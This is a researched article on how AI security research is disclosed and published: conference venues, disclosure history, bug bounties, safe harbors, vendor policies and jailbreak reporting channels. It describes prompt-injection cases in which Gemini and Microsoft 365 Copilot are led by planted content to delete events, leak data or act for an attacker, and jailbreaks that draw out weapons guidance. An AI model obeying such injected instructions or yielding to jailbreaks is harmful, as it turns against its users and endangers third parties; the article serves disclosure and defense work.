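# Publishing AI Security Research: Disclosure, Whitepapers, Conference Talks and Review

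## Where AI security research is published, and where its customs came from

AI security research studies how people can attack AI systems, or attack other people through them, and how to prevent such attacks. Much of the work is finding flaws in products already on sale. Publishing it poses a problem that most science does not, because a description that helps one reader fix a flaw may help another exploit it. The field took its customs for handling this problem from computer security, where researchers and software companies had argued for decades over whom to tell, when to publish and how much to reveal.

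### One finding in several forms

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how a calendar invitation could mislead Gemini, Google's AI assistant. An attacker sends the victim an invitation that contains instructions. When the victim next asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, Gemini reads the instructions and carries them out. The researchers tried this only on their own accounts. The project's website lists the effects, which include deleting calendar events, leaking emails through the browser and opening an apartment's windows.

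Researchers who found that malicious calendar invites could trick Google's Gemini first reported it privately to Google, with videos, on 22 February 2025. They used Google's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. Google asked for 90 days to build defenses, and they agreed. In June, Google asked them to print its reply in their paper. The public learned the details in August, about five and a half months after the report. Witts (2025), in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, covered a talk on the finding at the Black Hat conference, and the DEF CON schedule listed another 45-minute talk for 10 August. The researchers also posted a preprint, a paper made public without waiting for peer review.

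These forms do not all give the same picture of the flaw. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, but the researchers say they demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on the products the public was using at the time. The preprint includes both accounts, and a reader who saw only Google's would think the flaw less serious.

The preprint *EchoLeak* (2025), about a flaw in the office software assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, cites a report by the security team Aim Labs and an advisory from Microsoft. An advisory is a short notice of what a flaw affects and what users should do, usually issued by the vendor (the company that makes the product). Whitepapers and peer-reviewed papers are also common. A whitepaper is a technical report that its authors or their employer issue without outside review of the full text. A peer-reviewed paper is one that other researchers have read in full and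 accepted before publication.

### Five terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as answer. If a user asks for a meeting with a colleague, the agent finds a free hour in the calendar and sends the invitation. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which grants permissions, runs the tool calls and handles the output. For example, the harness shows the box that asks the user to confirm before the agent deletes an event. Google strengthened confirmations of this kind after the Gemini report.

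A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page with a soup recipe might include a line asking any AI reader to finish with a joke about penguins. An agent that summarizes the recipe and adds the joke has fallen for the injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its developer used training or filters to block. For example, a pupil might get an AI homework tutor to give a finished answer it should withhold by asking for it as a line in a play. A jailbreak usually involves a user working against the developer's rules, whereas a prompt injection like the Gemini one involves an outsider working against the user.

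A CVE is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program's public identifier for one software vulnerability. The Copilot flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32711, which lets readers tell that Microsoft's advisory and the *EchoLeak* preprint concern the same flaw.

### Three conferences in Las Vegas

Black Hat, DEF CON and BSides Las Vegas take place in the same week each August. All three choose talks from public submissions, and a speaker does not need to have written a paper.

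Black Hat, which dates from 1997, is the most commercial of these conferences. Black Hat (2026) announced more than 100 Briefings and more than 120 sponsored sessions for that year's edition. A review board selects the Briefings, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, while sponsors pay for their sessions. A talk "presented at Black Hat" could therefore be either kind, and the paid sessions are more numerous. DEF CON is far larger and more loosely organized. Its 2025 edition ran 874 sessions over four days in 61 tracks and "villages", themed areas that run their own programs. BSides Las Vegas is small and cheap.

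DEF CON's session and track counts, and the pass prices and recording figures below, come from Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), a study of 2,295 talks that the three events scheduled in 2025 and 2026. Semgrep sells tools that scan code for security flaws. It sponsored all three events in 2026, and its staff spoke at them.

| Event | Pass in 2026 | Audience, in Semgrep's view | Talks of 2025 on video |
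|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat | $2,495 to $3,399 | Leaders looking for problems worth paying to solve | 101 of 110 Briefings, on YouTube after seven months |
| BSides Las Vegas | $110 | Professionals who need definitions and threat models | 121 of 124 eligible talks, all released after four months |
| DEF CON | $520 to $600 | Enthusiasts who want to try something new | About a third; the quickest villages took a median of 61 days |

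Semgrep checked every scheduled talk in both years against the same list of 27 topics. For 2025 it also ran text analysis on 556 transcripts, about 3.2 million words. The share of talks about AI and machine learning rose by ten percentage points across the three events. The number of talks that combined AI with offense rose from 23 to 47, while the number that combined AI with defense fell from 19 to 17.

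Semgrep's totals imply about 1,123 sessions in 2025 and 1,172 in 2026, so a bigger program doesn't explain the doubling. But the labels are rough. Semgrep derived them from an automated search for offensive and defensive vocabulary, and for 2026 it had little beyond titles and abstracts, which it concedes are sales pitches. The two labels together cover at most 42 talks in 2025, when DEF CON alone listed 105 talks with AI as a primary theme, so most AI talks carry neither label. A doubling would probably survive some mislabeling, but a fall from 19 to 17 is too small to show a trend. Semgrep, which sells defensive tools, suggests that the rise in offensive talks could be a warning to companies to strengthen their defenses.

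For anyone who wants to check a claim, the study's more useful finding is how much of the program goes unrecorded. Semgrep puts the share at 54 percent, but it also counts 603 videos from 2025, which would leave about 46 percent of that year's sessions without one. On either figure, close to half the program or more exists afterwards only as an abstract, perhaps some slides, and the memories of those in the room. The abstract is a poor substitute for the talk. In the transcripts, Semgrep found that the average speaker at all three events was skeptical about AI, with doubts and qualifications that the abstracts had hidden. Someone who reads about a Black Hat talk in August may have to wait until the following March to hear what the speaker actually claimed, unless the speaker has also published a paper.

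### The academic conferences

Academic computer security has four leading conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Their program committees, mostly researchers, read complete papers. A striking demonstration can be enough for a conference talk, but an academic committee will usually also want to know what is new about the method, how often the attack works and how it compares with earlier attacks. Some committees also judge how the authors conducted the research, and USENIX Security has its own ethics rules.

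Academic review takes months, and some product flaws need to be disclosed sooner. The organizers of the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy therefore let authors give talks, post a preprint and report vulnerabilities to vendors while their paper was under review. They asked authors only not to advertise their results widely. A team can report a flaw to the vendor in spring, present it at a conference in Las Vegas in August and publish the reviewed paper the following year.

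Workshops attached to the big conferences take narrower or earlier-stage work. AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) meets alongside CCS in The Hague on 15 November 2026. The AISec series is much older than the current interest in language models. The organizers of RAISE's *1st Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* (2026) use double-blind review (authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names) and ask for practical relevance as well as new methods. They also welcome short papers on lessons from practice, which once went mainly to industry events.

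### Meetings devoted to AI security

Two meetings that began in 2026 draw on both traditions. [un]prompted, a conference for people who build, attack or defend AI systems in their daily work, first took place in San Francisco on 3 and 4 March. Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026* (2026) lists 55 talks on two stages. The program included reports of attacks as well as talks by engineers from Stripe, Salesforce and Google on how they protect their own agents.

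[un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2026), for a second edition on 27 to 29 October, excludes product pitches, undeployed frameworks and theoretical attacks without practical validation. Reviewers first score submissions without knowing who sent them. Technical depth and quality of evidence each count for 40 percent of the score, and relevance to practitioners and novelty for 10 percent each. An academic committee would probably give novelty more weight, but this weighting suits a field in which a careful account of a known attack on a real deployment may be more useful to defenders than a new variant tried in a laboratory. The organizers record every talk, publish the video and slides, and tell speakers to resolve any employer objections before submitting.

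Stanford University's conference differs in that it gathers results that have already drawn attention more than it looks for unpublished ones. In Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026), the organizers say that the program covers the most impactful AI security results of the year, and they invite nominations of speakers for the next edition. The program posted for 23 to 25 June supports this reading. It lists 29 talks, not counting a session of five-minute talks, and 18 of them come with a link to a paper and 28 with a video (Stanford Security Lab, 2026). Ben Nassi gave the first talk, and university researchers shared the stage with staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. At least three speakers had also appeared at [un]prompted in March.

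### Disclosure before AI

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet, and no organization was responsible for coordinating a response. As a direct result, the Computer Emergency Response Team was founded at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. Its coordination center, CERT/CC, received vulnerability reports, passed them to vendors and issued advisories.

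Many people who ran computers or broke into them found those advisories too late and too vague. On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list open to anyone. In *FROM THE MODERATOR*, Chasin (1994) reminded subscribers that the list was for detailed discussion of Unix security holes, "how to exploit, and what to do to fix them". Publishing a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix, came to be known as full disclosure. Its supporters argued that attackers often knew the methods already, so secrecy kept only the defenders ignorant (Goerzen and Coleman, *From subversives to CEOs*). System administrators could use the details to test their own machines, and publicity gave vendors a reason to act. Opponents replied that the lists armed attackers, and some called the pressure on vendors extortion.

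Microsoft's record gave supporters of public disclosure good evidence for their case. In March 1997 a developer released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as secure, and the company answered that this was not a security flaw. Hackers kept publishing, and by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority. Microsoft went on to hire some of its critics. Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign with much of the change. They rely heavily on interviews with the hackers, who have reason to remember it that way, but Microsoft's public reversal is documented.

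CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It would shorten the period if attackers were already using the flaw and lengthen it if the fix required changing a standard or the core of an operating system. It would warn vendors before publishing and credit the person who reported the flaw. It would not distribute exploits because, in its experience, few people benefited from them compared with the number harmed by attackers using them, though it gave no figures.

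The new policy took something from each camp. Government Technology quoted Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows NT flaws, describing the old suspicion that CERT "knew of things but never told anyone other than the vendor". Cooper thought the new policy was close to his own practice of waiting for the vendor's response first. The company SecurityFocus still often posted exploits while trying to reach the vendor. The phrase "full disclosure" had no agreed meaning. In July 2002, dissatisfied readers of Bugtraq founded a list by that name to promote immediate publication. Richter (2002) objected that to him the phrase meant handing over the information, expecting it to leak within two weeks and fixing the bug in the meantime.

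### The Lynn case

In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to speak at Black Hat about Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. He had worked out how an attacker could use a common type of programming error in Cisco's software to take full control of a router, according to CITP Blog's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*. eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* reported that Cisco had already fixed the flaw in releases since April. But Lynn thought Cisco had done far too little to persuade customers to install the new version or to explain why they needed it, according to Granick (2005), *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'*, an account by his lawyer that she calls partisan.

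ISS had supported the talk for weeks but withdrew two days before it, at Cisco's urging. According to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005), Cisco's representatives tore about 20 pages out of the printed conference materials. On Wednesday 27 July, Lynn told his audience that he had just resigned from ISS, then gave the talk anyway. By that evening the two companies had sued him and Black Hat. They claimed copyright in the slides and in fragments of Cisco's code, and alleged misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract.

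The parties settled within 24 hours, so no court decided any of these claims. Lynn and Black Hat agreed not to spread the slides, the video or the code any further, Lynn agreed not to release his work from ISS, and the companies dropped the case. eWeek reported that Lynn had promised not to speak about the flaws publicly. Granick, who negotiated the terms, says her side insisted on a clause leaving him free to discuss internet security lawfully, using materials he had obtained lawfully. The settlement left open whether a company can treat a flaw in its own product as a trade secret, though Granick doubted any court would think so.

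In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco said that it did not object to anyone identifying a flaw, only to Lynn and Black Hat going outside "established industry practices and procedures for responsible disclosure". Cisco and ISS had prepared a replacement talk that covered the flaw without Cisco's code or pointers to an exploit. According to Granick, Black Hat held that the slot belonged to Lynn, whatever he spoke about, and not to Cisco. She adds that his slides contained no exploit code and too little detail for listeners to build an exploit readily. Schneier on Security's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005) quotes Lynn's explanation that the companies had to do right by their shareholders and he had to do right by the country.

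In *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, Black Hat's founder, Moss (2005), maintained that Lynn had followed accepted disclosure procedures. Both sides were therefore appealing to the same norm, but they disagreed about who decides when a vendor has had enough time and how much detail is needed to show that a danger is real. Moss also claimed that the talk had led customers to patch thousands of routers, but he gave no source and had been a party to the dispute. Cisco's statement of 28 July, which promised customers a security advisory within a day, is firmer evidence that the talk had an effect. Lynn had wanted customers to get a clear warning, and the talk made Cisco issue one sooner.

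Moss did not change how Black Hat chose its speakers, but he asked vendors to publish a disclosure process with named contacts and stick to it, because companies that punish researchers drive them to publish anonymously or without notice. He cited Microsoft as the example to follow, eight years after its denial over the password tool.

### Why the compromise held

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed time. It was a compromise between vendors, who had wanted control over publication, and researchers, who had wanted pressure on vendors and public recognition. Vendors gave up their veto in return for a period of silence and, usually, the suppression of working exploits. Researchers agreed to wait until a set date to publish, and were named in the advisory. Customers, who had often been the last to hear of a flaw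 under the old practice, had no say in the compromise but could now expect to hear eventually.

This arrangement probably needed more than good will to last. The threat of full disclosure never went away, and CERT/CC argued in 2000 that without a responsible channel, people who find flaws feel driven to publish them to make the vendor act. A vendor that ignored a private report could still expect to read about the flaw on a mailing list. Announcing the publication date in advance, a practice for which Google's Project Zero team later became known, gave the vendor a deadline. Many of the hackers of the 1990s also now worked under their own names, for security companies or for the vendors themselves, and had careers that a reckless publication could damage.

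CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* says that most vendors and researchers in traditional computing have settled into a "reasonable rhythm" in which the vendor gets some time before wider publication. This is an experienced coordinator's judgment rather than a measurement, but the Gemini case fits it closely, with a private report, a 90-day period and talks in August. However, the arrangement requires someone who is responsible for the flaw and can fix it. CERT/CC once published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. It could not say whom to notify, because the method's inventors had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the companies that used it.

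## Getting permission to test and finding who will accept the report

Anyone who opens an account with an AI product accepts terms of service that may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A tester who sends a model a thousand prompts by script and saves the answers is arguably collecting data automatically. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that broad readings of such clauses can deter people from looking for flaws. Researchers who study jailbreaks also break the developer's usage policy when they ask a model for harmful output, even if they only want to report the answer.

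A developer can respond to safety research by closing the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accused AI companies of discouraging such research by implicitly threatening bans. A banned researcher also loses the easiest way to check whether a fix works.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, to prosecute good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, as Cisco sued Michael Lynn. It also isn't clear that "security research" includes coaxing a model into biased or dangerous answers. Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies,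 has urged the department to protect good-faith AI research as well.

### What a safe harbor promises

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal or account action against research done in good faith under stated rules. HackerOne has offered its clients a standard text for ordinary software since 2022. On 20 January 2026 it added one for AI research, which covers testing such as probing a model's behavior or getting around its safety measures. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorized work. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, which is important because testers often break those terms.

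The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A travel company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can authorize tests of the chatbot, but it can't waive the model developer's terms. Adopting the promise also doesn't change which reports a program accepts, so a company can promise not to sue over jailbreak research and still decline every jailbreak report. New HackerOne programs get the text for ordinary software by default, but the owner has to switch on the AI text, so a tester should look for it by name on the program's page.

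HackerOne also recommends that a company not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026 fall short of the first recommendation. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. However, it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows its research guidelines. The safe harbor clause does not mention account suspensions.

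### Rules of engagement and a standard report

In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, a group of 34 from machine learning, law, security and policy, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed that AI developers adopt more practices from software security. They asked outside evaluators to submit standard flaw reports, and asked developers to set up disclosure programs and protect evaluators with safe harbors. Under a safe harbor, the developer would publish rules of engagement listing what testers may and may not do, and would commit to taking no legal action against a tester without evidence that the tester had broken them. The company would have to point to an actual violation, whereas a "sole determination" clause leaves the judgment to the company.

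Anthropic's research guidelines are a fair example of such rules. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They must stay out of other people's accounts, keep no data, and report any data they come across by accident. They may not trick employees or make payment a condition of disclosure. The researchers who manipulated Gemini with calendar invitations kept within similar limits by using only their own accounts.

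The proposed flaw report records the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and some tags to help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, the group also wants reports to measure how often the bad output appears. Ordinary software usually fails the same way each time, but a model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and not on the next. "The agent forwarded the file in 14 of 20 attempts" is therefore much more useful to an engineer than "the agent can forward files to strangers".

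Longpre and Appel add that a bare email address is a poor way to receive such reports. They want an interface that lets researchers report anonymously and keep talking to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. They want bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

### What 264 vendors accept

Existing policies fall well short of these proposals. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, so that no company could qualify just by advertising "AI". For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, a website file that tells researchers where to report flaws, then searched bug bounty platforms, the web and the company's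 own site.

The researchers found 168 policies and divided them into elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. They labeled 422 passages to analyze what the policies said about AI. Two of the researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Ninety-six companies, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reports. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address, 16 percent accepted reports without paying for them, and 40 percent ran a bug bounty. Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws. Their policies tended to be better in other respects too. Of these policies, 67 percent included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of the rest, and 65 percent committed to a response time, compared with 31 percent of the rest.

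The figures for particular kinds of flaw rest on small counts:

| Flaw named in a policy | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Acting without authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
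| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17 percent for hallucination, but its own counts give 14. More importantly, the percentages cover only vendors that took a position. Of the 264 vendors, 216 don't mention AI flaws at all, so the 71 percent figure for accepting prompt injections doesn't apply to AI vendors as a whole.

Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when the policy described the damage, such as one customer reading another's data, and less willing when it named a technique. A researcher can therefore describe the damage in the report's title. "A stranger's email makes the assistant send out the user's files" and "prompt injection in the assistant" may describe the same finding, but the first title puts it in a category that no vendor in the sample excluded.

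Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because they say how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports, 29 add AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight exclude AI flaws from their programs but accept reports another way, without a reward. The 115 silent vendors accept reports of flaws but have not updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 are restrictive because 96 have no reporting channel and seven refuse AI reports outright. The boundaries are a little loose, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, while the study counts only 48 vendors that mention AI.

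A vendor's published policy is also weak evidence of how it will handle a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is among the silent vendors, yet it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Some vendors run private programs whose scope outsiders can't see. Conversely, a vendor may advertise an address that nobody reads. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give an example in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a jailbreak to the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

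### Current programs at three developers

Vendor policies change quickly. Piao and colleagues, whose 2026 USENIX Security study used data up to August 2025, list OpenAI among the vendors with only a side channel for AI issues. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of some of these issues. One category covers prompt injections that make a victim's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time.

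Whether Google accepts a report of a prompt attack seems to depend on whether the attack harms another user or only changes what the model tells the person typing. SecurityWeek reported that Google's dedicated AI reward program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accept prompt injections that affect a victim and exclude jailbreaks in the user's own session. A later survey by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent content violations elsewhere.

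| Developer | Ordinary software flaw | Prompt injection against a user | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bug bounty | Not named in the bug bounty rules | Email address; a bounty by application; an open program for cyber jailbreaks in one model |
| Google | Bug bounty | Accepted if it affects a victim | Feedback tools in the product |
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | Private campaigns from time to time, by application |

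Reporting channels also change. Anthropic has closed an older disclosure program and now directs reports to its bug bounty. A security.txt file is a quick way to check whether a reporting address is current, because it includes an expiry date. Anthropic's expires at the end of 2026.

### Why jailbreaks have the weakest channels

A bug bounty works best for a flaw that one engineer can reproduce and fix, so jailbreaks often fit badly. Meta excludes issues it cannot consistently reproduce, and OpenAI has argued that model safety problems are not standalone flaws it can fix directly. Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Many jailbreaks are also trivial. OpenAI's examples include a model using rude language or giving out information anyone could find with a search engine.

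Google's point about the user's own session holds for a rude poem but is much weaker when a model helps someone plan an attack, because the victims are people who never used the product. Google has also said that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right about the effort, jailbreak bounties are evidently workable when the developer defines the target narrowly, since OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for certain jailbreaks.

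OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) shows how narrow these programs can be. It covered a single product, ChatGPT agent, and applicants had to find one prompt that would make it answer all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions. Anthropic's invitation-only program in 2024 offered up to $15,000 for new jailbreaks that worked across many requests in high-risk fields such as chemical and biological weapons. A researcher who finds something outside such a contest, or between two contests, has fewer choices for reporting it.

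Many companies also sell products built on a model they don't control. They can change the harness but can't retrain the model, and their customers may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say which AI services they depend on and where those services accept reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a less innocent reason, that a developer may prefer not to receive reports at all. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of known dangers might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's support for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, since withdrawn, as a sign that developers worry about liability. This shows that developers worry, but not that any of them has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Overworked staff would also leave reports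 unanswered.

### Non-disclosure agreements and severity scores

Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a research institute that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Both have found universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. They know the reporting channels firsthand and would benefit from better ones.

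They object first to the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that researchers must sign to join the bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without its express consent. A researcher who signs may never be able to tell a government or the public what happened. It is also unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer may warn another whose model has the same weakness.

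Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. A working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous as soon as others can copy it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that nobody should post one before a fix. A technique that one developer has blocked may still work on a competitor's model. That is a reason to keep the details private for longer, but it is equally a reason to tell the competitor, which these agreements appear to make harder. The danger of publishing a full prompt also doesn't explain why a researcher could not say, after the fix, that a jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to block it.

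They propose that agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed. Researchers would also be free to notify governments and every developer whose model is affected. Both bounties would run all year and cover more kinds of harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves. Anthropic sets its jailbreak rewards at its own discretion, using an internal rubric. A developer that advertises how well its safeguards held up has a motive to call a successful jailbreak minor. They give no figures for how often this happens, though Gleave reports that developers have contested the severity of his organization's findings. They ask developers to publish their rubrics and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals.

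Anthropic's bug bounty rules exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them and ask for enough detail to replicate the problem. The claim that nobody outside the bounties can safely report a chemical or biological jailbreak to a developer is therefore too strong. But Anthropic's promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action are in rules written for infrastructure and code. A researcher could reasonably doubt that they cover jailbreaks, which the same rules put out of scope.

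#### Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks on much more open terms. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government reportedly suspended access to the model because of an alleged jailbreak that unlocked help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic took the episode as evidence that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. The company then opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which offers no payment. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit without an NDA, report the same jailbreak to other developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

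Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and closed about those involving weapons. The timing supports their view. But a defender can patch a software flaw that a model finds, while most people have no comparable use for instructions to make a pathogen. Anthropic could therefore reasonably want more secrecy about weapons jailbreaks even if the pressure were equal.

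With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is also developing a public scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic's early draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort turns it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

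The sum gives a provisional level, which graders may raise, for example when nobody can fix the problem soon, but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have rated as severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for measuring danger, but readers can learn little from a score without a date.

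On the fourth question, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is public, so the same jailbreak may be rated more severe once its finder publishes it. That is probably correct as an estimate of risk, but it also gives a developer that wants low scores a reason to want findings kept confidential. The scale lets an outsider dispute a rating in terms the developer has accepted, although Anthropic still assigns the rating and the scale covers only cyberattacks.

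### Sending one report to several recipients

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identity it had verified, and grade them on a rubric written with all the leading developers. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. Longpre and Appel had earlier proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center for all kinds of AI flaws.

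Neither body exists yet. The nearest thing is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool designed in part by several people who co-wrote the 2025 proposals. Its designers began by comparing 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three let a reporter stay anonymous. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that works on security for the US government, had 53. A researcher whose finding affected several developers had to fill in several forms, and there was little sign that developers passed reports to competitors.

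Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted details that nearly every existing form omits. For example, developers need to know whether someone reached a model through its website, an API or another company's product.

The form takes a reporter through eight steps. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the ordinary process ends and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, can be a crime regardless of any company's safe harbor.

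The other two answers determine which questions follow. A reporter must complete six fields and may complete up to 30. When the reporter names a product, the form links to the policies that the flaw may violate. It then produces a standard report that people and software can read. Reporters can download the report without identifying themselves or leaving a copy on the server. They can then choose who should receive it from a prefilled list of likely recipients.

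CERT/CC can take over from there because FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate work on software flaws. Specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This could help with the problem CERT/CC had when it published its note on classifiers and could not say whom to notify. Someone would still have to work out which products contain the flaw, but a lone researcher would no longer have to guess at customer lists.

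*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the tool as a demo when it came out on 1 July 2026. It automatically delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, and reporters had to send the finished report to anyone else on the list themselves. Several developers advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to act on the reports they receive. The designers had security researchers use the form to report flaws they had found earlier, then fixed the points that confused them. The designers have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

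### Routing three findings

Suppose a researcher tests an office assistant that a small software company built on a large developer's model, and finds that it sometimes deletes files without showing the box that asks for approval. Before reporting this, the researcher should check that no setting had turned the box off. Anthropic, for example, does not count it as a flaw in its coding agent when a user has turned on automatic acceptance of edits and other software then runs the changed files. The fault in the office assistant is in the harness, so the report goes to the small company, through the contact in its security.txt file or its bug bounty. The model's developer has nothing to fix and needn't be told. "Files deleted without the user's approval" is a better title for the report than one that mentions AI. If the company has no channel for reports, CERT/CC accepts them about any vendor's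 system.

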